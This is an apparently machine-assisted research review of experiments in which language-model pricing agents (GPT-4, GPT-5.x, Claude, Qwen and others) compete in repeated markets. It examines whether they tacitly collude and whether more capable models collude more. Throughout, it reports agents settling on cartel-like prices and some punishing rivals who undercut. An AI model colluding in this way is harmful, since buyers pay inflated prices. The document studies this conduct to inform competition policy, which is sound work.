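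These results give reason to doubt that a quick test of planning will predict collusion. The planning test was a single decision that a player could get right by luck, and such noise usually makes a real effect look smaller. The students also played with people of mixed ability, whereas the large gap in the sorted sessions developed among players of similar ability. Still, the pricing game is the most market-like game here, and measured planning ability in that game did not help predict who kept prices high.

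### Playing against a known punisher

People may fail to cooperate because they misunderstand the incentives or doubt their partners. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the doubt by telling 100 students that their opponent was a computer program playing the grim trigger strategy. With the study's payoffs, a player should always cooperate if the chance of another round is above 50% and always defect if it is below. Altruism should hardly matter, because no person receives the opponent's points.

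Students responded strongly to the incentives. In the first round, 9.5% cooperated when the chance of another round was 10%, and 76% did when it was 70%. But only two of the 100 played optimally throughout, and 52 cooperated at least once after defecting, which can't help against an opponent that always defects once the player has defected.

Students' scores on seven reasoning questions that reward reflection over impulse predicted how well they played. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 26 more points (totals ranged from 3,285 to 4,185) and fewer pointless returns to cooperation. The scores did not predict how much students cooperated overall. A separate bias toward or away from cooperation accounted for more of the variation in play. Among lower-scoring students, those who described themselves as more patient cooperated more, even though their patience in daily life had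 no bearing on the best strategy. Among higher-scoring students, patience did not raise cooperation, and the actual chance of another round had a stronger effect.

In this experiment, ability therefore made people better at judging when to cooperate, which sometimes meant cooperating less. Someone who reasons well should cooperate less than others when the game is likely to end soon. High scorers also seem to have been quicker to defect in a round that they guessed would be the last. After adjusting for the different chances of continuing, their cooperation rate was 28 percentage points lower in the fourth round than in the first, compared with 10 points lower for low scorers.

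Duffy and colleagues suggest that the same gamble could explain some of the defections that Proto and colleagues counted as errors. That seems unlikely for most of them. In Proto and colleagues' game, a player who defected gained 2 points but lost at least 23 in later rounds if play continued, so the gamble made sense only for someone at least 91% sure that the round was the last. The actual probability was 25%.

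### Knowing that the partner scored lower

A player's ability also affects how others treat them when the others know about it. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2021) used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs and the same 75% chance of another round. All 100 participants in this part of the experiment took the Raven test. In some sessions, the screen then showed players their own score and their partner's approximate score.

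Disclosure cut the odds that a player opened with cooperation by 65% in the first half of the session. After ten games, the first-round cooperation rate was about 15 percentage points lower than in sessions without disclosure. The higher scorer in each pair drove the change, with their odds of opening with cooperation falling by over 75% when they learned that they had outscored their partner. The lower scorers bore much of the loss because they cooperated more often with partners who defected. The higher scorers eventually learned that defecting was not worthwhile, and the difference in earnings between the two kinds of session mostly disappeared.

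In the version published in 2024, Lambrecht and colleagues attribute the fall in cooperation to the more intelligent players trusting a partner less when they know the partner is less able. A forecast based only on incentives and the players' abilities would have missed this fall, because neither had changed. In a market, a capable seller has a similar reason to undercut a rival that it believes is too simple to follow a price increase or punish a price cut.

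### How far this carries over to AI agents

In all of these games, the money that cooperating players earn comes from researchers, not customers. The evidence from people that altruism adds little when cooperation is profitable therefore can't show how altruism affects collusion in markets, where concern for buyers could reduce it.

Firms that buy the same pricing model could create an arrangement similar to the sessions that sorted people by ability. Two copies of one model would have equal ability, like partners in those sessions, but they would also share much else. For markets with different models, the experiments with mixed groups and disclosed scores are a better guide. In those experiments, the outcome depended on who was paired with whom and what each player knew about the other.

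The gap in cooperation between high-scoring and low-scoring groups appeared only after several games, as players learned from a series of partners. A language model that starts each market without memories of earlier ones resembles a participant in the first few games, when agreeableness affected cooperation but reasoning scores made little difference. However, the model may have learned much about repeated games in training, and it can learn about its rival over hundreds of rounds in a single market.

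The participants were also mostly university students, who differ far less in reasoning ability than small and advanced language models do. A wider range could make ability a stronger predictor among AI agents than among people. Among the most capable systems, though, ability could be a weaker predictor. In the stag hunt, both groups of students could do what the game required, so their scores stopped mattering. If every leading model can foresee retaliation and resist a short-run gain, differences in ability will no longer explain which of them collude, and any remaining differences in collusion must come from something else, such as their instructions or dispositions.

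## Do language-model sellers act on long-run incentives?

A language model may charge high prices because it values later rounds and expects its rival to retaliate against a price cut. It may also charge them because it can't work out which price is profitable, or because it is repeating advice against price wars from its training text. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have changed one thing about the sellers at a time, such as their instructions, their notes or what they can see of each other.

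### Can the models find a profitable price?

Fish and colleagues first tested five models, each as the only seller, so that no rival could help it keep prices up. Each model played three runs of 300 rounds. It passed a run if most of its prices in the last 100 rounds were within 5% of the most profitable price, which is about 1.80 in the standard market. GPT-4 passed all three runs, and after round 100 it earned 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of rounds. Claude Instant settled on a price in every run, but never the most profitable one. GPT-3.5 settled on a price in one run, also not the most profitable one, and Llama 2 never answered in the required format.

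GPT-4 found the right price more reliably when it could keep notes. It remembers nothing between rounds, so the researchers had it write down its plans and insights each round and showed them to it in the next, along with the last 100 rounds of market data. It found the right price in 12 of 12 runs with these notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every round.

A seller that can price well alone might still misjudge a market with a rival in it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this by running two sellers on an open 32-billion-parameter model in the standard market. They didn't reveal the demand formula, and they gave both sellers a discount factor of 0, so that only the current round mattered. Over ten runs, the average price was 1.472, almost exactly the competitive price. The model could therefore find the competitive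 price against a rival, so an inability to find it can't explain the model's higher prices under other instructions.

### The same incentives in different words

Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 against itself 21 times with each of the two versions of its instructions mentioned earlier. Both versions told the agent to explore different strategies. The profit version repeated the profit goal and added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The sales version encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

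Both versions produced prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher under the profit version. The profit version's prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profit came close to the monopoly level. Under the sales version, the average price was 1.69, the average profit was 28.6, and the collusion index was 0.55.

The remark about selling more did not teach the agents anything, since fresh agents with either version answered yes in all 20 trials when the researchers asked whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. A similar change of emphasis affected profits in auctions where two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits when they win earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%, close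 to the competitive result of zero.

The wording affected prices even though the payoffs were identical under both versions. This does not rule out strategic reasoning, because patient sellers can sustain many different prices and the payoffs alone do not determine which one they choose. A few words about profit or sales might steer two capable sellers toward a high or a low price, so a capability score alone would predict the price poorly.

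The researchers also paired an agent that had the profit version with one that had the sales version. The agent with the profit version charged more and earned less than the other. It charged less than it had against a copy of itself, so it took some account of its rival.

These results come from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The February 2026 rerun with GPT-5.2 used only the profit version. It confirms that a newer model still prices above the competitive level, but it didn't test whether wording has the same effect on that model.

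### How agents respond to a rival's price

In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, Fish and colleagues looked for reward and punishment in the prices themselves. They used rounds 101 to 300 of the GPT-4 runs to estimate how an agent's price depended on its own previous price and its rival's. When the rival's previous price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price was on average about 0.01 lower with the profit version and about 0.002 lower with the sales version. Price changes also lasted longer with the profit version, where 48% of a change carried over to the next round, compared with 28% with the sales version.

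Punishment and ordinary competition could both explain why the agents lowered their prices when a rival did. The agents with higher prices responded more strongly, which is consistent with punishment. But a selfish seller that considers only the current round also lowers its price in response to a rival's cut, and in the standard market it does so by about four times as much as the GPT-4 agents did.

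The estimated response also looks too weak to deter undercutting. If one seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and stayed there, the estimates for the profit version imply that the other would drop to about 1.90 in the next round and eventually to 1.87. The undercutter would earn about 39 per round, compared with 33.75 if it had kept colluding. The agents might respond more sharply to a cut this large than to the ordinary price changes on which the estimates are based, but the experiment did not test this with a staged price cut.

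### Writing a fear of price wars into an agent's notes

In a more direct test in the August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues split the GPT-4 agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 expressed a wish to avoid one, and 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit version.

They used three of these sentences in the test described earlier, replacing an agent's plan and comparing its next price with the original one. Over 3,024 comparisons from rounds 2 to 13 of the 42 original runs, the new price was 0.039 higher on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. When they used four sentences about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower.

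The two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions from the same starting points, so erasing the agent's other notes cannot explain both results. The content of an agent's plan therefore influences the prices it sets.

It is harder to say whether the agent understands punishment. One of the three sentences began "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", which gave the agent both a reason and a pricing instruction. An agent that merely obeyed its notes would also have charged more. A cleaner test would insert only a prediction, for example that the rival matches every price cut, and leave the agent to work out how to respond.

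The written plans can also mislead. One of the 20 topics the researchers identified in them was reducing production costs, and some agents planned to consult a production team, although costs were fixed and there was no such team. These ideas probably come from business writing in the training data, and some of the warnings about price wars may too.

### Changing how much the future matters

If long-run incentives keep prices high, prices should fall when sellers care less about the future. Fish and colleagues tested this prediction in 2025 with GPT-4. They changed the sales version of the prompt to say that the agent should prefer earlier profit to later profit, while still maximising profit over many rounds. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the change.

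This was a weak test, because a seller needs very little patience to sustain such prices. In the standard market, the grim trigger can hold a price of 1.69 at any discount factor above about 0.17, and a seller that slightly prefers earlier profit has a discount factor far above that. The agents were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars in their plans as they were under the sales version, yet prices stayed the same, which is another reason not to infer an agent's strategy from its text.

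Keppo and colleagues produced a much larger change by stating the discount factor as a number. Two patient agents (discount factor 0.95) charged 1.80 on average, 22% more than the competitive price of 1.47. If both charged exactly 1.80, their collusion index would be 0.90. A patient agent and a short-sighted one (discount factor 0) charged 1.62 on average, 10% more than the competitive price. Two short-sighted agents did not raise prices.

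The theory predicts the difference between the two matched pairs. The mixed pair is more puzzling, since a grim trigger fails if one seller ignores the future. In the model behind Keppo and colleagues' predictions, sellers could choose only a collusive price or the competitive one, so the mixed pair should have been competitive.

A patient seller can raise prices without punishment, though, if it predicts that its rival will always choose the best price for the current round. Its most profitable steady price is then about 1.64, and the rival's best response is about 1.55. These prices average 8% above the competitive price, close to the observed 10%. In the one run that the researchers describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. One seller that plans ahead may therefore be enough to raise both prices, but this calculation shows only that the result is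 consistent with such planning.

The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, using five runs per condition. Prices moved in the predicted directions but went much too far:

| Pair of GPT-5-mini agents | Average price | Compared with 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 2.00 | +36% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.05 | −29% |

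Two sellers that both charged 2.31 would earn about 23.9 each, barely more than the 22.3 they would earn under competition. If both charged 1.05, they would earn about 2.3 each, and either could more than triple its profit for the round by raising its price to 1.33. Neither pair chose prices that suited its stated goal. The patient pair's pricing was collusion only in the sense that buyers paid more, since the sellers gained almost nothing. GPT-5-mini seems to have taken the instruction as a signal to price high or low, without calculating how high or low.

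GPT-5-mini also responded strongly to a direct instruction not to collude. With that instruction, two patient agents charged 1.04, just above their cost of 1.

### Hiding the rival's prices

A seller can punish a price cut only if it notices the cut. Keppo and colleagues extended the threshold for the grim trigger to cover this. In the notation used earlier, with M for the profit from colluding, D for the profit from undercutting and N for the competitive profit, collusion holds if

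**δ ≥ (D − M) ÷ [D − M + ρ(M − N)]**

where ρ is the probability that the rival detects the cut. If detection is certain, this is the ordinary threshold of 0.39 in the standard market. At ρ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.56, at ρ = 0.1 it is 0.87, and if the rival never notices, no seller is patient enough.

In the experiment, both agents had a discount factor of 0.95, but only one could see the other's past prices. The average price rose by 7% instead of 22%. In the run described in detail, the agent that couldn't see its rival's past prices stayed at 1.60. The other agent tried a higher price, found that its rival did not follow, and settled at 1.55 to win more customers.

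This fits the theory, but the agent without the data could still have detected a rival's price cut from its own sales, because demand in this market has no random element. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts to 1.66, the other's sales drop from 37 units to 22. With its own price unchanged, only a price cut by the rival could cause that. A seller good at modelling its opponent would have noticed, so the lower prices suggest that the agent was poor at inferring what its rival was doing.

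### More sellers, smaller models and a different algorithm

Keppo and colleagues also raised the number of patient sellers from two to five. They measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, although that benchmark should fall as more sellers join. The last two columns below recalculate the comparison using the standard demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Rise over 1.47 | Competitive price with that many sellers | Rise over that price |
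|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers settled at exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. Prices fell as more sellers joined, but five sellers still charged 15% more than they would have under competition. The 15% figure is an underestimate because the five sellers' prices never converged, so it is based on the lowest price in the final round.

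"Converged" here means that no two sellers' prices differed by more than 5% for 100 rounds in a row. Two sellers reached this point after 195 rounds on average, and four sellers after 542. Each extra seller makes the test harder to pass even if nobody behaves differently, because it fails if even one seller's price is an outlier.

Trouble coordinating is a likelier reason for the fall in prices than impatience. Five agents must settle on one price without talking, and each has more rivals to doubt, as in the experiments with larger groups of people. Impatience doesn't explain the fall, because five sellers using a grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor above about 0.62, and these agents had a discount factor of 0.95.

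The researchers varied ability more directly by pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version. The pair charged 21% more than the competitive price, almost as much as two copies of the larger model, but took more than twice as long to converge. In the run described in detail, the larger model kept its price steady and the smaller one gradually followed. The larger model then moved its price to about 1.75, slightly below the smaller model's 1.80. At those prices, the larger model would earn about 34.3 per round and the smaller one 30.0.

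This could mean that a capable seller can lead a weaker one into high prices, or that both models were already capable enough. An experiment with two copies of the smaller model would help separate these possibilities, but the researchers didn't run one. They also didn't measure strategic capability, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to it.

Collusion was least stable when the language model faced a Q-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which price has earned the most after each pair of previous prices. The program had first trained against a copy of itself. The pairing mainly made prices less stable, and the two agents' prices did not converge within 1,000 rounds. The lower price ended 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% above if it continued. The researchers class both results as low collusion, although they class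 7% as medium when one seller lacked data.

A program that has stopped learning should be easy to model, because its next price depends only on the last two prices. The language model had up to 1,000 rounds to work out this rule. Instead, in the run described in detail, it held its price steady to encourage cooperation, then cut the price when the program didn't respond. It wrote that it wanted to "foster cooperation and long-term profitability for both sellers". A strategic seller that wants its rival to keep prices high could write this, and so could a seller that cares about its rival's profit.

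### Passing up the competitive outcome

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) studied sellers that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. In a Cournot market, the price depends on total production, so firms collude by producing less. Each firm could also invest up to 20% of its starting profit to lower its costs. The main experiments used GPT-4, which was almost three years old by then. Two later versions, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, did worse in preliminary tests.

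GPT-4 reached the competitive outcome in three of three runs against a program that always produced the competitive amount, and in three more against a program that chose its best response to the previous round. But when two GPT-4 agents faced each other in nine runs of 300 rounds, they sometimes produced as little as half the competitive amount. Average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level, and profits were usually higher too.

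Deshpande and Jacobson then checked whether the agents could have reached the competitive outcome. From every round of every run, they simulated what would have happened if both firms had switched to best responses. Production took three steps on average to come within 1% of the competitive amount. The agents had also invested close to the best amount. They conclude that the agents knew how to optimise and restricted production deliberately.

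The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The simulated firms used the market's exact profit formula, whereas the agents had to learn from past results, so the simulated firms could reach the competitive outcome more easily. Choosing investment was also easier than choosing production, because investing the maximum was always best.

The runs against programs are better evidence that GPT-4 could find the right production level, because it did so using the same kind of feedback. But the programs either kept production fixed or moved steadily toward the competitive outcome, while a second GPT-4 agent kept experimenting. If both agents happen to cut production in the same round, each sees its profit rise and may attribute the rise to its own cut. They could drift into high prices this way even if neither had any idea of punishment. Random mistakes alone would not explain the result, because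 they should have made production too high about as often as too low.

GPT-4 also showed limited foresight in the runs against the best-responding program. In most markets of this kind, a seller whose rival responds to its last move can earn more by departing from the competitive amount, as the patient seller could in the pricing example. GPT-4 instead settled on the competitive amount, as a seller that ignored its rival's reactions would.

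The researchers also ran three markets with five firms of unequal size. The four largest firms produced less than the competitive amount, and prices averaged 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The smallest firm, with 5% of the market, produced more than its competitive amount, which was in its interest because its production hardly affected the price. It earned over twice its competitive profit. When the researchers replaced the two largest firms with best-responding programs, prices fell almost to the competitive level and the smallest firm no longer produced well above its competitive amount. Because the same model behaved differently depending on its position in the market, the GPT-4 agents were not just following a rule to produce little.

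### Which abilities did the experiments test?

In some experiments, researchers changed something relevant to a particular ability and measured the effect on prices. In others, they inferred the ability from the agents' writing or from the prices.

| Ability | What researchers changed | Effect | What rests on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning over many rounds | The stated discount factor | Prices 22% above competitive for two patient sellers, about 0% for two short-sighted ones | Whether agents compared future profits or took the number as a cue |
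| Predicting the rival | Access to the rival's past prices | Rise in price fell from 22% to 7% | Whether agents with the data forecast their rival's reactions |
| Understanding punishment | A sentence in the agent's plan | Price 0.039 higher or 0.038 lower, depending on the sentence | Whether agents held back because they expected retaliation |

The discount factor changes a seller's objective, access to data changes its information, and an inserted sentence changes its prompt, but none of these affects its strategic ability. Comparing the larger and smaller models did vary ability, and prices hardly changed. Adding sellers made coordination harder, which tests the ability to settle on a shared price, but the agents' skill stayed the same.

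The strongest evidence that incentives matter is the gap between patient and short-sighted pairs of sellers. The gap is large and comes from directly changing the instructions, and for the 32-billion-parameter model, the short-sighted pair ended almost exactly where theory predicts. The evidence that sellers understand punishment is the weakest, because it consists of written plans, small changes in behavior after sentences were inserted, and price patterns that ordinary competition could also produce.

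Keppo and colleagues say their experiments do not show how the models arrive at collusive prices. The models might reason their way to these prices or reproduce material about pricing from their training data. The researchers see little need to settle this for competition policy, because buyers pay the higher price either way.

Whether a model reasons about incentives or recalls textbook examples matters more for predicting collusion in a new market. A model that reasons about incentives should adapt when the number of rivals, the delay in noticing price cuts or the closing date changes, while one that recalls textbook examples may price high only in markets that resemble them. Keppo and colleagues used unfamiliar numbers in their single-round checks to rule out memorised answers, but kept the much-studied standard market for the repeated games. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by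 1, 3.2 or 10 so that agents could not simply recall the published prices, though agents could still have recalled the general advice to avoid a price war.

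## Do more capable models collude more when they cannot communicate?

Keppo and colleagues compared only two models of different sizes, which is too few to show a trend. Studies that put many models into the same market provide better evidence.

### Nine models in the standard market

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets where two or three copies of the same model competed for 300 rounds without exchanging messages. Three were commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), and the other six were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Lee and Park instructed the models to pursue long-run profit, and in one of two versions of the instructions they added that a lower price may attract the competitor's customers. Each two-seller average covers 6 or 10 runs, and each three-seller average covers 6.

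The published two-seller scores need correction. Two identical sellers cannot earn more on average than the monopoly profit, so no round should score above 1, yet some rounds reached 1.161. The paper's appendix lists competitive and monopoly profits of 18.3 and 31.6 per 100 potential buyers, but the market's stated parameters imply 22.3 and 33.75. Under the appendix's benchmarks, a profit of 33.75 gives a score of almost exactly 1.161. It therefore seems that the agents played in the standard market and that Lee and Park scored them against benchmarks that were too low. On the published scale, perfectly competitive sellers would score about 0.30 instead of 0. The three-seller benchmarks are nearly right.

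| Model | Two sellers, published | Two sellers, recalculated | Three sellers, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5 | 0.561 | 0.30 | 0.271 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.370 | 0.08 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.181 | −0.14 | 0.096 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.298 | −0.69 | −0.548 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.815 | −1.29 | −0.684 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.887 | −1.38 | not run |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.134 | −1.66 | −0.585 |
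| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.196 | −2.90 | −1.573 |

The correction does not change the order. The three commercial models rank highest, which would happen once in 84 times if the order were random. They also rank highest with three sellers, but this adds little evidence because the models are the same.

The correction changes how much collusion there is to explain. Haiku 4.5 earned about what competitive sellers would earn, and Mistral 7B earned slightly less. Lee and Park report that all three commercial models colluded less when a third seller joined. On the corrected scale, the drop is clear only for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's score barely changed, and Haiku 4.5 scored higher with three sellers than with two.

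### Prices too low to be competition

A score far below 0 means that the sellers earned much less than they could have earned without any cooperation.

In the two-seller market, an index of about −1.95 means zero profit. Overpricing can't push profit below zero, so any lower score means the sellers charged less than their costs. Llama-3.1 8B scored −2.90, losing about 11 per round for every 100 potential buyers. A seller could have ended its losses by charging at least its cost of 1, whatever its rival did. Qwen-2.5 32B earned about 3.2 per round, what two sellers would earn if both charged 1.07. At those prices, either seller could have raised its profit to about 8.3 by moving to 1.33 on its own.

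Buyers gain from such prices while they last, but the sellers are making mistakes. The index therefore combines the basic pricing skill a model needs to reach 0 with whatever raises its score above 0. A model that sells at a loss scores as less collusive than one that competes perfectly, although neither is colluding. If every negative score is counted as 0, the scores become 0.79, 0.30, 0.08 and six zeros, and the gap between strong and weak models is much smaller than the published range of more than three points.

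The set-up made mistakes likely because the prompts that Lee and Park print don't include the unit cost. Each round, the agent sees its own last price, its rival's last price and its total profit so far. An agent selling below cost would have to work this out from a falling or negative total.

The set-up may also have inflated some models' scores. Agents could choose any price from 0 to 4. Two sellers that always charged 2.00, the middle of that range, would have an index of 0.96, and three would have an index of 1. Sonnet 4.5's median round under the profit instructions scores about 0.97 on the corrected scale. It may have reasoned its way to its prices, but it would have scored about the same by simply picking a round number.

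### How much the ranking shows about capability

The commercial models differ from the open ones in more than capability. Two of the three come from Anthropic and the other from a second developer, and each developer trains its models in its own way. If something in Anthropic's training favours stable, high prices, the top three places are not independent results.

Scores within the groups do not follow capability either. Among the Qwen models, the 14B version scored highest and the 32B version lowest, although Lee and Park ran the 32B model in compressed form, which may have weakened it. GPT-5 scored well below Sonnet 4.5, though Lee and Park describe GPT-5 as the state of the art in early 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 as a mid-tier model.

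Lee and Park's settings may have affected some models more than others. They limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so a model that reasons at length may run out of room before it has compared its options. They also report using the same randomness setting for every model, including GPT-5. But *Who Leads and Who Collects*, by a different Lee, reports that GPT-5 models accepted only another value, so it is unclear exactly how GPT-5 ran in Lee and Park's experiments.

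The results also depend on the wording of the instructions, and the samples are small. In three two-seller runs with each version, Haiku 4.5 had a corrected index of 0.49 with the profit version and −0.32 with the reminder about attracting customers. Under that reminder, it ranked below Mistral 7B, so the commercial models no longer held all of the top three places. Llama-3.1 8B's index fell even more, from −1.9 to −3.9, while Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 0.86 to 0.71.

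All three commercial models date from 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so the comparison does not show how the most capable current models behave.

### Cheap models from four developers

Lee compared cheap models from four developers in markets where four sellers competed for 200 rounds. Of the 11 market compositions, four used the same model for all four sellers, six used two copies each of two models, and one used all four models. Lee ran each composition 20 times and measured outcomes over the last 50 rounds.

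The markets with a single model came out as follows, against a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05:

| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Usual opening price | Developer's price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 2.50 | $5.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 3.00 | $1.50 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 2.74 | $1.20 |
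| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 1.87 | $0.40 |

GPT-5 nano's score is negative mostly because it charged too much. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. Its written plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near its rivals' prices. Gemini made a similar mistake in four of its runs, where every seller stayed at the opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

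The highest and lowest indices differ by 0.94. In Lee and Park's corrected two-seller results, Sonnet 4.5 differs from GPT-5 by 0.48 and from Haiku 4.5 by 0.71. Developers' cheapest models therefore differ from each other at least as much as models from different tiers do. Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a fixed property of each model.

Capability could still be the property that matters. The cheapest tier covers a wide range, and the four indices fall in the same order as the developers' prices per million output tokens. This match is only weak evidence that capability matters, because it would occur by chance one time in 24 and the difference between Claude and Gemini is small enough to be noise.

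Haiku 4.5 allows a more direct comparison because both studies used it. It captured 79% of the possible collusive gain with four sellers in Lee's market, but only about 8% with two and 19% with three in Lee and Park's. Theory predicts the opposite, that collusion should be harder with more sellers. Lee's agents knew their costs, saw the last 20 rounds and kept short notes. Changes of this kind moved one model's index by as much as 0.7, nearly the whole range across the four developers. A capability score for Haiku 4.5 would be the same in both studies, so it could not explain the difference between them.

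### Who raises the price and who profits from it

In mixed markets, Gemini pushed prices up. It always opened at 3.00, then lowered its price for about 30 rounds before almost holding it steady. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had an index of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone. Markets with only DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.24, and those with DeepSeek and Gemini reached 0.73. Claude opened lower than Gemini, and its markets with DeepSeek reached only 0.33. When all four models shared a market, the index averaged 0.02, and half of the runs ended near the competitive level.

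GPT-5 nano mainly prevented prices from stabilising. Prices stabilised in 11 of the 100 runs that included it and in 102 of the 120 that did not. Two copies among four sellers were enough to have this effect.

The mixed-market effects are suggestive. None of the seven effects remained significant in Lee's main test after correcting for multiple testing, although the drop in the market with all four models remained significant in a second test.

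The model that raised prices most did not earn the most. In markets that combined Gemini with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small difference gave the DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87 and the Gemini sellers 0.59. Across all pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT-5 nano. Lee compares this pattern to price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and its rivals charge slightly less and take more of the customers.

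Fear of punishment doesn't explain these prices well. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut Gemini, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude did so 18% of the time. With its rivals at their average prices, one DeepSeek seller could have raised its profit for the round by about 30% by cutting its price to about 1.51. It may not have done so because it expected retaliation, or because it never calculated the gain.

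These markets therefore fit the outcome definition of collusion better than the strict definition, which requires reward and punishment. Much of the price level came from where the models started and when they stopped adjusting, neither of which requires much planning.

### Similar models with different information

Firms also decide what their pricing agent sees. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of deploying language models in a market where the products are identical and every buyer chooses the cheapest. One kind of agent saw the full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every round. Another saw a summary of its own past profits. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigned probabilities to a list of possible prices, and a program then used those probabilities to draw its prices.

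Two agents with the full record kept prices well above cost, while two agents with summaries started high but soon dropped to the lowest prices on the list. Both kinds of agent used the same broad class of models.

The two kinds of agent differed in several ways, so the researchers also changed features one at a time in a market with differentiated products. Prices stayed high when the agent had to pick from 21 fixed prices or gave probabilities instead of a single price. Prices fell much more when the rival's prices were hidden or a summary replaced the full record. The size of each effect is uncertain because each version had only five runs and results varied widely between runs.

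The agents' written notes changed in the same way. Between 96% and 99% of the notes discussed the rival when agents had the full record and could see their rival's prices, compared with 3% to 6% when they had summaries and could not see those prices. A model that can predict its rivals may therefore not try to if its instructions and data direct its attention elsewhere.

Capable pricing can also help buyers. Bichler and colleagues set the agent with summaries against four learning programs that adjust their prices by trial and error. Over 2,000 rounds, the agent earned 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting programs that were still exploring high prices. In a single run, an agent with the full record faced a program that raises its price after a sale and lowers it after a round without one. This agent instead matched the program's price from round 3 onward.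 The program made a sale at each tie and raised its price again, so both prices reached the maximum by round 21.

The agent with the full record did less well against a program that also learned from its rival's prices. The program priced slightly below the agent's high price and earned 71% of the combined profit over 300 rounds. The agent stopped setting high prices after about 200 rounds. Whether a skilled agent raises prices depends on how its rival responds as well as its own ability.

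### Model size, generation and reasoning

A cleaner test of capability compares models from one developer under the same conditions. Tran and Yu (2026) make several such comparisons in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and also test whether sellers punish undercutting. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare the rival's next price in the two markets. Both markets use the same random draws as far as the software allows, so any difference in the rival's price comes mainly from the cut.

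A seller's response to a rival's price cut counts as punishment only if it is stronger than that of a selfish seller that considers only the current round. In the two-seller pricing market, such a seller would respond to a 10% cut by lowering its own price by about 0.37 for each 1.00 of the cut. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort lowered its price by 1.01 for each 1.00, but responded less strongly when told to consider only the current round. Of the nine models or settings in the pricing tests, it was the only one that punished undercutting without instructions to do so.

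Two open models from the same developer, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, kept their prices near the competitive level under the same kind of instructions. Giving gpt-oss-20b the same high reasoning effort did not make it punish, so longer reasoning alone does not explain GPT-5.2's response.

But punishing did not reliably keep GPT-5.2's prices at a profitable level. Two of its eight runs reached cartel-like prices. One settled above the monopoly price, one ended with the sellers' prices far apart, two settled at low prices, and prices in the other two were still falling at round 100. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, but the difference was not statistically significant.

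Tran and Yu also tested open models under a simpler prompt. The smallest, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, charged far more than a monopolist would, with a price index of 13, where 1 is the monopoly price. The 4-billion version scored 2.0 and the 8-billion version 1.9. The larger models' prices were more sensible but still too high, whereas the Qwen-2.5 models in Lee and Park's market charged too little. Tran and Yu then multiplied all prices by ten, which should not change the index for a seller that calculates its profit. The index changed for six of the seven open models or settings tested, which suggests that the models were anchoring on the numbers they were shown.

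In a separate trading market, the more capable model appeared to collude less. Traders who know an asset's true value can profit by buying or selling it, but their orders move the price against them, so they collude by trading less than they would under competition. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, traded even less than a cartel would, yet it earned slightly less than competitive traders and did not punish a rival for trading more. GPT-5.5, with reasoning on, traded almost exactly the competitive amount. Trading volume alone would therefore have made the weaker model seem more collusive.

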